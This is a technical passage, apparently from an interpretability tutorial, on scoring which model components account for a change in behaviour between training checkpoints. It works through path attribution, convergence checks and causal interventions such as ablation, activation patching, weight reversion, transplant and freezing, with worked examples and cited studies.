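Linearization error would matter less if it inflated every score by the same factor, because the ranking would survive. But components differ in curvature. Suppose components A and B each move from 0 to 1, and that at position $x$ the gradient is $-1+0.2x$ for A and $-1.5+2x$ for B. Adding up gradient times movement over the whole interval gives the true changes:

$$\int_0^1(-1+0.2x)\,dx=-0.9, \qquad \int_0^1(-1.5+2x)\,dx=-0.5 .$$

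A lowered the loss more. If we divide the movement into $n$ equal steps and use the gradient at the start of each, the estimates become $-0.9-0.1/n$ for A and $-0.5-1/n$ for B.

| Steps | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.000 | −1.500 | B | −1.100 |
| 2 | −0.950 | −1.000 | B | −0.550 |
| 3 | −0.933 | −0.833 | A | −0.367 |
| 4 | −0.925 | −0.750 | A | −0.275 |
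| 8 | −0.913 | −0.625 | A | −0.138 |
| Exact | −0.900 | −0.500 | A | 0 |

With one or two steps, B wrongly comes first, because its gradient starts steep and flattens quickly. The order is right from three steps onwards, although the total is still off by about a quarter.

Using the gradient at the end of the interval instead does not help. At $x=1$ the gradients are −0.8 and +0.5, so B would appear to have raised the loss.

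### Straight-line attribution

More gradients require more points between the checkpoints, but nobody saved the models that training passed through. Straight-line attribution creates substitutes by blending the two checkpoints. A blend with $\alpha=0.3$, for example, has every parameter 30% of the way from its old value to its new one. The score of component $c$ is

$$s_c=\sum_{i\in c}\Delta_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial M}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta_0+\alpha\Delta)\,d\alpha ,$$

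where $M$ is the loss or a smooth behaviour measure. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix a set of prompts and compute $M$ at both checkpoints.
2. Choose a number of points $K$ and build the blends $\theta_0+\alpha_k\Delta$ with $\alpha_k=(k-\tfrac12)/K$. For $K=4$, these lie at 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% of the way.
3. Compute the gradient of $M$ for each blend on the same prompts.
4. Average the $K$ gradients, multiply each entry by its parameter's update, and add up the products within each component.
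5. Compare the sum of all scores with the measured change in $M$, then repeat with $2K$ points.

The method adapts integrated gradients, which attributes an image classifier's output to pixels by averaging gradients along a straight line from a black image to the real one. Arora and colleagues apply the same averaging to activations, between two inputs. *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution* (2021) was an early application to parameters. It looks for the filters, or small groups of weights, that let an image network repair particular kinds of damage. The paper rejects ranking filters by how much their weights changed, because that gives the same list for every kind of damage. A gradient-based score can give a different list for each behaviour measure.

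The number of points needed depends on where they are placed. *Restoring without Forgetting* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages gradients at 50 points between a network that reproduces its input and one that repairs a specific type of damage. These points include one end of the line but not the other, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/K$. With a point in the middle of each interval, as in step 2, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/K^2$. In the example with A and B, a single gradient at $x=0.5$ gives exactly −0.9 and −0.5. Real gradients rarely change at a constant rate, so one midpoint is seldom enough.

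LoRA and low numerical precision can both spoil the blends. In LoRA, blending $A$ and $B$ separately generally makes their product follow a curve, whereas scaling the product itself keeps it on a straight line. Many models also store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. If a weight changed by only one such step, all its blends round to one of the two checkpoint values. Computing the blends and running the network in 32-bit arithmetic avoids this rounding.

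### Checking that the scores have converged

The *completeness gap* is the difference between the sum of all the scores and the measured change:

$$\text{gap}=\sum_c s_c-\big[M(\theta_1)-M(\theta_0)\big].$$

A large gap shows that there are too few points, but a small gap is weaker evidence that there are enough, because errors in different components can cancel. If one score is 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low, the gap is zero but the ranking may be wrong. The second run in step 5, with twice as many points, is still needed even when the gap is small.

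A researcher can compare the two runs component by component. One cautious rule is to accept the order of two components only if their scores differ by more than either score changed at the last doubling. In the A and B table, going from two steps to four changes B's score by 0.25, but A leads by only 0.175, so the order is unsettled. Going from four to eight changes B's score by 0.125, and A's lead grows to about 0.29, so the order can be accepted. If many components fail this test, the researcher can report them as a tied group or compute more points.

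The number of points that worked for one model is a poor guide to how many another model needs. As described earlier, Eichin and colleagues found that ten points were too few even between consecutive steps of a small Transformer. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used seven points for LoRA adapters on a 32-billion-parameter language model.

Atkinson and colleagues trained the adapters to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine to buy, according to hidden preferences. They then asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute. Its reports were accurate with some adapters and not with others. The researchers scaled each adapter from off to on and scored every row of its weight update twice, once for the choices and once for the reports. The two sets of scores were more alike in the adapters that led to accurate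 reports, with an average cosine similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others.

The difference between the two groups depended heavily on the number of points. It was 0.06 with one point, 0.10 with two, 0.10 with three, 0.31 with four, 0.29 with five, 0.27 with six and 0.26 with seven. Someone who compared only two points with three would have concluded that the calculation had converged, at well under half of the final value. Comparing two points with four shows that it hadn't. Atkinson and colleagues consider the estimate stable from four points onwards. That is reasonable for an average over 32 pairs of adapters, but it doesn't show that the score of any particular row had settled.

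Their measure also shows why the gradient at the trained end can be useless. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's outputs with a scaled adapter were from its outputs with the full adapter. At full strength this divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero too. A first-order score computed there would be exactly zero for every row.

Atkinson and colleagues added a causal test by switching on only the weight matrices with the highest scores on one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the others to recover the same share of the effect. Randomly chosen matrices also recovered more of the effect in the accurate adapters, so the two tasks seem to share weights there regardless of the ranking. The test supports the comparison between the groups,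 but it doesn't show whether the size of each score is right.

### What happens between the checkpoints

With enough points, straight-line attribution is an exact answer for a route that training probably did not take. Suppose that the loss is $-a(1-b)-b$ and that training goes through three stages:

1. $a$ moves from 0 to 1, and the loss falls from 0 to −1.
2. $b$ moves from 0 to 1, and the loss stays at −1.
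3. $a$ moves back to 0, and the loss still stays at −1.

Attribution along the real path gives the whole −1 to $a$ and nothing to $b$, because $a$ lowered the loss and $b$ only took over its role later. In the saved checkpoints, $b$ goes from 0 to 1 and $a$ is 0 in all of them, so straight-line attribution gives −1 to $b$ and nothing to $a$. The completeness gap is still zero, and doubling the number of points does not change the result.

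Saving intermediate checkpoints helps because one can compute a straight-line attribution for each interval and add the scores. With one extra checkpoint after the first stage, $a$ and $b$ each receive −½. With another after the second stage, the scores match the real path. This suggests a second convergence test, which varies the number of checkpoints instead of the number of points. A researcher with nine checkpoints can compute the scores from all nine, then again from every other one. If a component's score changes noticeably, it depends on the path, and the checkpoints may be too far apart.

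Stable scores rule out only detours that last long enough to appear in the saved checkpoints. Checkpoints saved every hundred steps would miss nearly all of the rapid reversals that Lan and colleagues found in ResNet-20, and could not show the last layer's lag either.

Using a few saved checkpoints takes much less computation than following every step. Nine checkpoints with eight points in each of the eight intervals require 64 gradients on the measurement prompts, while following every step of a 1,000-step run with the 1, 4, 1 rule requires about 2,000.

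### Nearly straight training paths

A few checkpoints would be enough if the parameters moved in a nearly straight line. Recent evidence suggests that they come close in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's values over training and measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of a weight's variation that the line accounts for. In their main run, more than 70% of weights had an $R^2$ above 0.7. The pattern held across 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three reinforcement learning algorithms. For supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, the $R^2$ values centred on about 0.4.

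For comparison, fitting a line to a random walk with no trend gives an $R^2$ of about 0.44 on average, because a random walk tends to wander off in some direction. The supervised result is therefore not evidence of a straight path. The RLVR result is well above 0.44 but is still consistent with some movement off the line.

Wang and colleagues attribute the linearity to noise in the reward. RLVR rewards or penalises a whole answer, so it penalises a sound reasoning step when a later mistake makes the answer wrong. Over many updates the noise largely cancels, leaving a steady drift towards the most common successful patterns. As evidence, they report that adding noise to supervised fine-tuning raised the median $R^2$ from 0.43 to between 0.57 and 0.58. Replacing AdamW with plain SGD, or raising the learning rate to ten times its typical value, left the RLVR paths just as linear.

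Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, looked for the straight part of the training path. For each weight matrix, they collected the total change at every step and found the single direction that accounted for most of it. The distance travelled along that direction grew almost linearly, with an $R^2$ above 0.98 for most matrices. They depict the full path as curved because the weights also moved in other directions. When they kept only the main direction, the models retained nearly all of their gain in mathematics. Movement in the other directions therefore mattered little to the final behaviour, but it could still have affected an attribution score computed from every step.

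If every weight moved at a constant rate, the straight line between two checkpoints would be the real path, and straight-line attribution would give the same scores as LCA. So a few checkpoints are a safer basis for attribution in RLVR than in supervised fine-tuning. Neither group computed component scores, and Wei and colleagues studied only one algorithm, using Qwen models on mathematics. It is still sensible to test the path by dropping checkpoints, particularly for alignment training with other kinds of reward.

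### Linear weights do not make behaviour linear

A straight path removes the uncertainty about the route, but the gradient can still change along it. Wang and colleagues explain why with a single layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. During training the weights change, and so does the input, because earlier layers are changing too. If both change linearly with time $t$, the output is

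$$(W_0+t\,\Delta W)(x_0+t\,\Delta x)=W_0x_0+t\,(\Delta W\,x_0+W_0\,\Delta x)+t^2\,\Delta W\,\Delta x .$$

The last term grows with the square of time. It is a cross term like those in the linearization error, since it appears only when both this layer and earlier ones change. Further layers add terms with higher powers of time.

In the layer that Wang and colleagues measured, the squared term was negligible. The log-probabilities of words in a fixed set of texts also changed roughly linearly during training, with $R^2$ typically near 0.8. But a quantity can have a high $R^2$ and still curve a lot. One that grows like the square root of time gains half its total in the first quarter of training, yet a straight line fits it with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The gradient at the first checkpoint would be badly misleading for such a quantity.

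Accuracy is further from linear. RELEX, a method from Wei and colleagues, uses the first part of an RLVR run to predict later checkpoints by continuing along the main direction of each weight matrix at a constant rate. The predicted models lie exactly on a straight line in weight space, so any nonlinearity in their performance must come from how behaviour depends on the weights. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, for Qwen3-8B-Base, with predictions from the first 50 steps.

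| Predicted step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 73.9% |
| 100 | 84.6% |
| 200 | 84.9% |
| 400 | 86.2% |
| 500 | 84.7% |
| 750 | 57.4% |
| 1,000 | 22.7% |

Accuracy rises by 10.7 percentage points in the first 100 steps, then levels off and later collapses, although the weights keep moving at the same speed. At the initial rate, accuracy would reach an impossible 127% by step 500. The collapse depends on the direction of the line. When Wei and colleagues based the prediction on the first 125 steps instead of 50, accuracy was still 85.6% at step 1,000. Accuracy levelled off early in both cases.

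Unlike a single gradient, straight-line attribution can account for such a bend if it uses enough points. The number of points needed also depends on the behaviour measure. Even for the same two checkpoints, a few may be enough for the log-probability of a fixed answer, while a measure that levels off partway through training needs more.

### Evidence from attribution to training data

Methods that attribute behaviour to training examples face a related problem. They predict how the final model would differ if training had left out certain examples, and many carry a first-order approximation through the run. Their error rates do not transfer directly to component scores, because these methods predict the result of a hypothetical run, while component scores divide up a change observed in the actual run. Testing the predictions requires retraining the model, whereas measuring the completeness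 gap of a component attribution requires only evaluating two checkpoints.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that the approximation gets worse with larger learning rates and longer stretches of training. They removed single examples, retrained, and compared the predicted and actual effects. For Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model, the rank correlation was 0.67 at a learning rate of 0.0000005 and 0.28 at a rate 12 times as high. In small digit classifiers, the ranking of examples within a batch was almost perfect when only a few training steps remained, even at the highest learning rate they tried.

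In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) report an even sharper contrast. They trained small language models on web text and arithmetic, and used a method called MAGIC to estimate how removing blocks of training text would change the loss on unseen problems. MAGIC computes a derivative backwards through every optimiser step. Over a full run of 30,518 steps in a model with 86 million parameters, this derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, until 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the derivative's size kept the scores finite, but their rank correlation with retraining results was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, neither distinguishable from chance.

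In four windows of 100 steps, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. Those windows came from a different model, with 152 million parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of interval length. In the smaller model, which gives more direct evidence, the correlation was 0.90 to 0.99 in short windows with large batches but −0.08 in a window of 400 steps. Lee and colleagues also varied the batch size, however, so noisier batches may explain some of the drop.

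## Running the causal test

Using more gradient points makes an attribution more accurate, but it doesn't show what the model would do if one component were different. To find that out, a researcher has to change the component and rerun the model. The researcher can do this in several ways, and two careful causal tests of the same component can produce opposite results.

### Six interventions

Let $M(\theta,x)$ be the value of the behaviour measure when a model with parameters $\theta$ processes prompt $x$. The earlier model has parameters $\theta_0$, the later one has parameters $\theta_1$, and $x'$ is a reference prompt. Component $c$ has weights $\theta_c$ and output $h_c$. In the table, the expression after a semicolon describes the researcher's edit.

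| Intervention | Measured effect | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $M(\theta_1,x)-M(\theta_1,x;\,h_c=r)$ | Does the later model need this output? |
| Activation patching between inputs (noising) | $M(\theta_1,x)-M(\theta_1,x;\,h_c=h_c(x'))$ | Does it need what this output carries about $x$ as opposed to $x'$? |
| Activation patching between inputs (denoising) | $M(\theta_1,x';\,h_c=h_c(x))-M(\theta_1,x')$ | Is that information sufficient for the behaviour? |
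| Activation patching between models | $M(\theta_1,x)-M(\theta_1,x;\,h_c=h_c^{\text{old}}(x))$ | Does the new behaviour need the change in this output, whatever caused it? |
| Weight reversion | $M(\theta_1,x)-M(\theta_1,x;\,\theta_c=\theta_{0,c})$ | Does the new behaviour need this component's update? |
| Weight transplant | $M(\theta_0,x;\,\theta_c=\theta_{1,c})-M(\theta_0,x)$ | Is this component's update sufficient? |
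| Freezing and retraining | $M(\theta_1,x)-M(\theta_1^{-c},x)$ | Does training have to change this component to produce the behaviour? |

In an ablation, $r$ is zero, the component's average output, or an output sampled from another prompt. The model $\theta_1^{-c}$ comes from repeating the training run with $c$ held at its old weights.

Only reversion, transplant and freezing test a component's update, while ablation and patching between inputs test the trained component. Patching between models mixes the two, because a component's output can differ between models even when its own weights are the same.

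### What to put in the component's place

Suppose a head outputs about 5 on every prompt. Later layers may rely on that constant, so setting the output to zero can damage the model even if the head contributes nothing to the behaviour under study. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant and removes only the variation between prompts. Replacing it with an output sampled from another prompt uses a value the head actually produces, although that value may not fit the rest of the current prompt.

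Removing any large set of components does some damage, so an ablation needs a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the important components for six tasks in five language models and set them to zero. They then subtracted the damage caused by removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. Removing the chosen components did clearly more damage than removing random ones on five of the tasks, but not on Boolean logic.

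They also removed the components chosen for other tasks. On average, removing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's components did, depending on how they had chosen the components. They reached the same conclusions when they replaced the components' outputs with averages instead of zeros. So if removing a head stops a model from refusing harmful requests, that head may be necessary for almost every task, and it makes sense to test unrelated tasks as well.

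The replacement value matters even in a simple additive model. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers components that each add $\beta_i\alpha_i(x)$ to a score whose sign is the model's decision. Patching component $i$ from a donor prompt $A$ into a receiver prompt $B$ changes the score on $B$ by

$$\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(A)-\alpha_i(B)],$$

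whereas removing the component changes it by $-\beta_i\alpha_i(B)$. Patching depends on how much the component differs between the prompts, and ablation on its level at the receiver alone. Neither number limits the other.

Patching and ablation can disagree even with only two components. Let the score be $a_1+a_2$, with values (1, 1) on the donor and (−½, −½) on the receiver. The scores are 2 and −1, and their opposite signs give different decisions. Patching either component into the receiver gives 1 − ½ = ½, which flips the receiver's decision. Setting either component to zero gives 0 − ½ = −½, and replacing it with its average over the two prompts gives ¼ − ½ = −¼, so neither ablation flips the decision. Someone would therefore judge each component decisive from patching alone but dispensable from ablation alone.

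The patch and the ablation disagree because they substitute different values. Editing weights instead of activations does not cause the disagreement, since Khemais proves that deleting a direction from one component's output weights has exactly the same effect as deleting it from that component's activation.

The same split appeared in a small transformer that Khemais trained to look up values in a list. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP changed the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the weights at the same site left 57% of answers correct.

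### Backup components

Ablation can also miss a component's contribution because another component compensates for its removal. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model that can complete "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with "Jessica". *Name mover heads* copy the right name to the output. If a researcher removes them, *backup name mover heads* copy it instead. Removing a backup head on its own has little effect.

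Noising and denoising together reveal this situation. Let $M_{ij}$ be the behaviour when the component is in state $i$ and the rest of the model in state $j$, where 1 means the value from the original prompt and 0 the value from the reference prompt. Noising measures $M_{11}-M_{01}$ and denoising measures $M_{10}-M_{00}$. Their difference is the *interaction*,

$$M_{11}-M_{10}-M_{01}+M_{00}.$$

| Case | $M_{00}$ | $M_{10}$ | $M_{01}$ | $M_{11}$ | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
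|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Noising misses a component that has a backup, and denoising misses one that needs other components to be active. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors in GPT-2 small. Noising missed the backup name movers because of negative interactions. Denoising gave near-zero scores to heads that detect repeated names, because their contribution depends on other heads being active.

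How much this changes a ranking depends on the reference prompt. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising scores was 0.996 when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the drink-giving task, it was 0.919 when the reference prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when the prompts differed more. In larger versions of GPT-2, the correlation fell as low as 0.10. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction vanishes if the later layers respond linearly, and that its upper bound shrinks as the two prompts' activations get closer.

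The effects of removing single components also don't predict the effect of removing several together. In the same model, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the drop from ablating only the 26 heads known to perform the task.

Testing a particular pair of components takes four runs. Let $A$ be an earlier component and $B$ a later one that reads its output, with $A'$ and $B'$ their replacement values. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose the contrast

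$$[M(A',B')-M(A',B)]-[M(A,B')-M(A,B)],$$

which measures how much $B$'s effect changes once $A$ has changed. Patching one component at a time omits both runs in the first bracket. For one earlier head and one name mover in GPT-2 small, the effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so in that case the single-component measurement carried over. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. A hundred heads form 4,950 pairs, so this test is practical only for a shortlist.

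### Restoring old weights

Weight reversion began as a way to study networks trained from random initial weights. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) saved the weights at the start of training, trained the network, reset one layer to its starting values and measured the error without further training. They called a layer "critical" if resetting it ruined the network's performance and "ambient" if it made almost no difference.

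In a small digit classifier with three hidden layers, only the first layer was critical, and the others could be reset to their initial weights. But when Zhang and colleagues instead drew new random weights from the same distribution, accuracy dropped to chance whichever layer they replaced. The trained layers had evidently adapted to their neighbours' starting values, so a reversion has to use the saved initial weights.

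The experiments also give limited support to the idea that a layer can move far without its movement affecting performance. In the digit classifier, the distance a layer had moved had no obvious relation to the harm done by resetting it. In VGG16, a photograph classifier, resetting some upper layers was harmless even though some of their individual weights had moved far. On average, however, the weights in these layers had moved less than those in the critical layers. Many ambient layers in other networks had barely moved, so resetting them barely changed their weights.

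Resetting several layers together usually harmed the network, even when resetting any one of them alone did not. In a digit classifier with five hidden layers, resetting every layer except the first ruined the network, but about half of the layers could be reset together without ruining it if they alternated with trained ones. Near-zero reversion scores for each of ten components therefore don't mean that all ten updates are unnecessary.

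### Reversion against transplant

The interaction formula also applies to weight updates. If state 1 means trained weights and state 0 means old weights, reversion measures $M_{11}-M_{01}$ and transplant measures $M_{10}-M_{00}$. Components whose updates can replace one another have low reversion scores and high transplant scores.

The CLIP model trained on financial charts, described earlier, was an extreme case. Liao and colleagues also trained CLIP to recognise flowers, types of land use in satellite images, and aircraft. The table gives the accuracy lost by reverting each group of weights and the share of the total gain recovered by transplanting it. "Attention" here means only the value and output weights, which determine what a head writes.

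| Task | Attention: loss | Attention: share recovered | MLP: loss | MLP: share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.000 | 0.808 | 0.014 | 0.989 |
| Flowers | 0.015 | 0.547 | 0.050 | 0.862 |
| Satellite images | 0.010 | 0.869 | 0.024 | 0.960 |
| Aircraft | 0.061 | 0.428 | 0.127 | 0.682 |

Unlike path attributions, these scores need not add up to the total change. On charts, the two recovered shares sum to 1.80, while the two reversion losses sum to 0.014, less than 2% of the 0.849 gain in accuracy. Dividing each score by the sum therefore would not give a meaningful percentage of responsibility.

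The two groups could stand in for each other because they corrected many of the same mistakes. Of the chart images that the original model got wrong, 79% came out right with either transplant. For aircraft, where reverting either group did more harm, the figure was 25%.

Transplants also need a control. Liao and colleagues compared the attention weights with ten random sets containing the same number of updated weights from each layer. On charts, the attention weights recovered 74.5% of the improvement in loss, while the random sets recovered 55.5% on average. Only the difference of 19 percentage points can count as evidence that the attention weights contribute more than randomly chosen ones.

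### Swapping weights instead of activations

It might seem simpler to run both models on the same prompt and patch activations from one into the other. The trouble is that a component's output depends on its input as well as on its own weights. For a layer that multiplies its input $z$ by weights $W$, putting the old output into the later model removes

$$W_1z_1-W_0z_0=(W_1-W_0)\,z_1+W_0\,(z_1-z_0).$$

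The first term comes from the layer's own update, and the second comes from changes in earlier layers. If $W$ is 2 in both models and the input rises from 1 to 3, patching cuts the output from 6 to 2 even though the layer's weights did not change. Reverting the weights leaves the output at 6, which correctly shows that the layer had no update.

The problem is worse for the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching it at one layer replaces everything that earlier layers have written at that position. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, therefore swap weights, and do so separately for each token of the text:

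$$\theta_c(t)=\begin{cases}\theta_{0,c} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t)=0\\ \theta_{1,c} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t)=1.\end{cases}$$

The researcher chooses the switches $\gamma_c(t)$ in advance. The software then runs the model one token at a time. For each token, it loads the fine-tuned weights for the selected components, processes the token, stores the keys and values needed for later tokens, and restores the original weights. It does not change anything computed earlier.

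Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four language models of 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on invented facts about which actors had appeared together. They then gave the models prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the five most likely next tokens.

Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else gave accuracy close to zero. The fine-tuned weights at these two positions were therefore jointly sufficient and necessary. For some models and prompts, one of the two positions was enough. The model can attach the new fact to the actor's name as it processes the name, or retrieve the fact just before answering.

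To find the components that look up the facts, Nief and colleagues trained a second version of each model on sentences of the same form that gave the facts in only one direction. Models trained this way generally can't reverse a fact, so this version had learned the task but not the answers. In Gemma and Llama, they restored most of the missing accuracy by transplanting the attention output matrices and MLPs of the last quarter of the layers into this version, at the last token only.

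An ordinary weight transplant would have shown that these weights matter, but not at which point in the text. Testing by position greatly increases the number of possible tests, and Nief and colleagues tried only a few. The results also depended on how the models were trained. With a learning rate ten times lower and ordinary text mixed into the training data, each position was less effective alone. When they trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about recent films, the overall pattern was the same but again weaker.

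### Freezing a component and retraining

All the tests so far leave the other components as they are. If a researcher instead freezes a component and repeats the training, the others can learn to compensate. A component can therefore have a large reversion score and a freezing score of zero.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two in ResNets, which consist of many similar blocks. The table gives error rates on photographs. "One reset" is the average error rate when they reset the tested blocks one at a time after training. For the next column, they froze all of those blocks at their random starting values throughout training, and for the last, they left the blocks out of the network.

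| Dataset and network | Normal | One reset | All frozen | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

Freezing all the blocks from the start did much less harm than resetting them all after normal training. Freezing raised the error of ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 by only 0.63 percentage points. The remaining layers had learned to work with blocks that never changed. In fine-tuning, a frozen component keeps its pretrained weights, which are far more useful than random ones, so the other layers should be able to compensate even more easily.

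A freezing score is the right evidence for deciding which components to train, but it is poor evidence of what a component did in a past run, because the retrained model may have found another solution. Scoring each component also requires a separate training run, which takes a lot of compute. Runs can differ even with nothing frozen, so the score has to be larger than that normal variation.

### Broken hybrids and noisy scores

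Reversions and transplants create hybrid models that no training run produced. If a hybrid fails, the component's update may have been essential, or the old and new weights may not work together. Nief and colleagues saw signs of incompatible weights in some hybrids, which gave most of their probability to common words such as "the". They suspect that mixing the weights left these models uncertain and therefore more likely to predict frequent words.

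A successful transplant is easier to interpret than a failed one, because a mismatch between weights is unlikely to produce the right behaviour by accident. After a failure, a researcher can measure the hybrid's loss on unrelated text. If that loss has risen sharply, the edit has damaged the model generally, and the test provides little evidence about the behaviour.

Edits can also replace one behaviour with another. Khemais's list-lookup task had two kinds of query, plain keys and disguised ones that the network first had to decode. In one trained network, ablating a single attention head made it wrongly decode 93% of the plain keys. Ablating the same head together with the MLP in its layer made it treat 97.7% of the disguised keys as plain. Overall accuracy fell by similar amounts in both cases, so it would not have distinguished these opposite errors.

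These results came from one of five networks that Khemais trained on the task. Across the five, the highest rate of the first error under any tested ablation ranged from 41% to 93%, and the highest rate of the second ranged from 1% to 97.7%. A causal test can be exact for one trained model and still poorly predict what the same training would produce with a different random seed.

The choice of prompts adds more noise, particularly for small components. Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of components for each example of a task, then kept those that were selected in at least half of the examples. These recurring components typically made up 89% of an example's selection for heads and MLP blocks, but 4% for individual neurons.

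An effect of zero measured on a limited number of prompts is also only an estimate. The reversion that left CLIP's accuracy unchanged on 780 charts has a 95% interval from −0.8 to +0.8 percentage points. This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs.

### Attribution patching is an estimate

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to test. Attribution patching, the activation score described earlier, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run:

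$$\hat I_c=\big(h_c(x')-h_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_c}\bigg|_{x}.$$

Like the first-order score for weights, it can fail when the gradient changes along the way. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify two situations in which it overlooks important components.

One source of error is *saturation*. An attention head that divides its attention between two positions turns a score $s$ into a weight $1/(1+e^{-s})$. At $s=6$ the weight is 0.998 and the curve's slope is only 0.0025. If the reference prompt lowers the score to 0, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.015, but it actually falls by 0.498. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

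The other is *cancellation*. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect one is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is.

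Their improved method, AtP\*, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It adds the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose a model has ten layers and a single later layer carries the component's whole indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The result is 1.08 / 9 = 0.12, so the method no longer misses the component. AtP\* is meant to avoid missing components, and its result is close to 0.10 here partly by luck.

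Neither version is a causal test, because neither involves replacing the component's output and observing the result. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the estimates to decide which components to test first, then actually patch the highest-scoring ones. This reveals components with inflated scores but not those the estimates missed. To check for those, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large an effect they could still have missed.

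Real patches are needed because the fast methods that researchers use as substitutes can be inaccurate. Li and Subramani compared two such methods, both of which multiply the difference in activations by a signal passed backwards through the network. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, so at least one method must often rank components differently from actual patching.

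## Why an exact attribution can still disagree with an intervention

Evaluating the gradient at enough points along the path makes a path attribution as accurate as needed. The scores then add up to the true change in behaviour, with no linearization error. But they can still disagree with interventions on the same components, even in a model with only two parameters.

### Two parameters that only work together

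Let the behaviour score be $B=ab$, and let training move both parameters from 0 to 1, so $B$ also rises from 0 to 1. The earlier loss, $1-\theta_1\theta_2$, is $1-B$ with $a=\theta_1$ and $b=\theta_2$. A two-layer network with one weight per layer works this way, because a signal gets through only if both weights are nonzero.

As before, each parameter receives ½ on the straight path, and if $a$ moves first, $b$ receives the whole 1. If $a=t^p$ and $b=t^q$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, then $a$ receives $p/(p+q)$, which can be any fraction between 0 and 1. Credits can also fall outside that range. If $b$ first rises to 2, $a$ then moves to 1, and $b$ finally returns to 1, then $a$ receives 2 and $b$ receives −1.

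The interventions give different numbers again. Setting either parameter back to 0 in the trained model removes the whole behaviour, and transplanting either one into the old model adds none of it.

| Score | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, straight path | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Exact, $a$ moves first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact, $b$ moves first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First-order, gradient at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
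| Weight transplant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First-order, gradient at the end | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight reversion | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In this example, the first-order scores match the interventions perfectly, while the exact scores match neither. $B$ is linear in each parameter when the other is held fixed, so the gradient at the start of training predicts the effect of a transplant, and the gradient at the end predicts the effect of a reversion. Computing the gradient at more points during training would make the attribution more accurate but move it away from both effects. In real networks, the behaviour is also nonlinear in a single component, so first-order scores predict interventions less well, but a more accurate integral still doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of an intervention's effect.

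### Equal credit, opposite interventions

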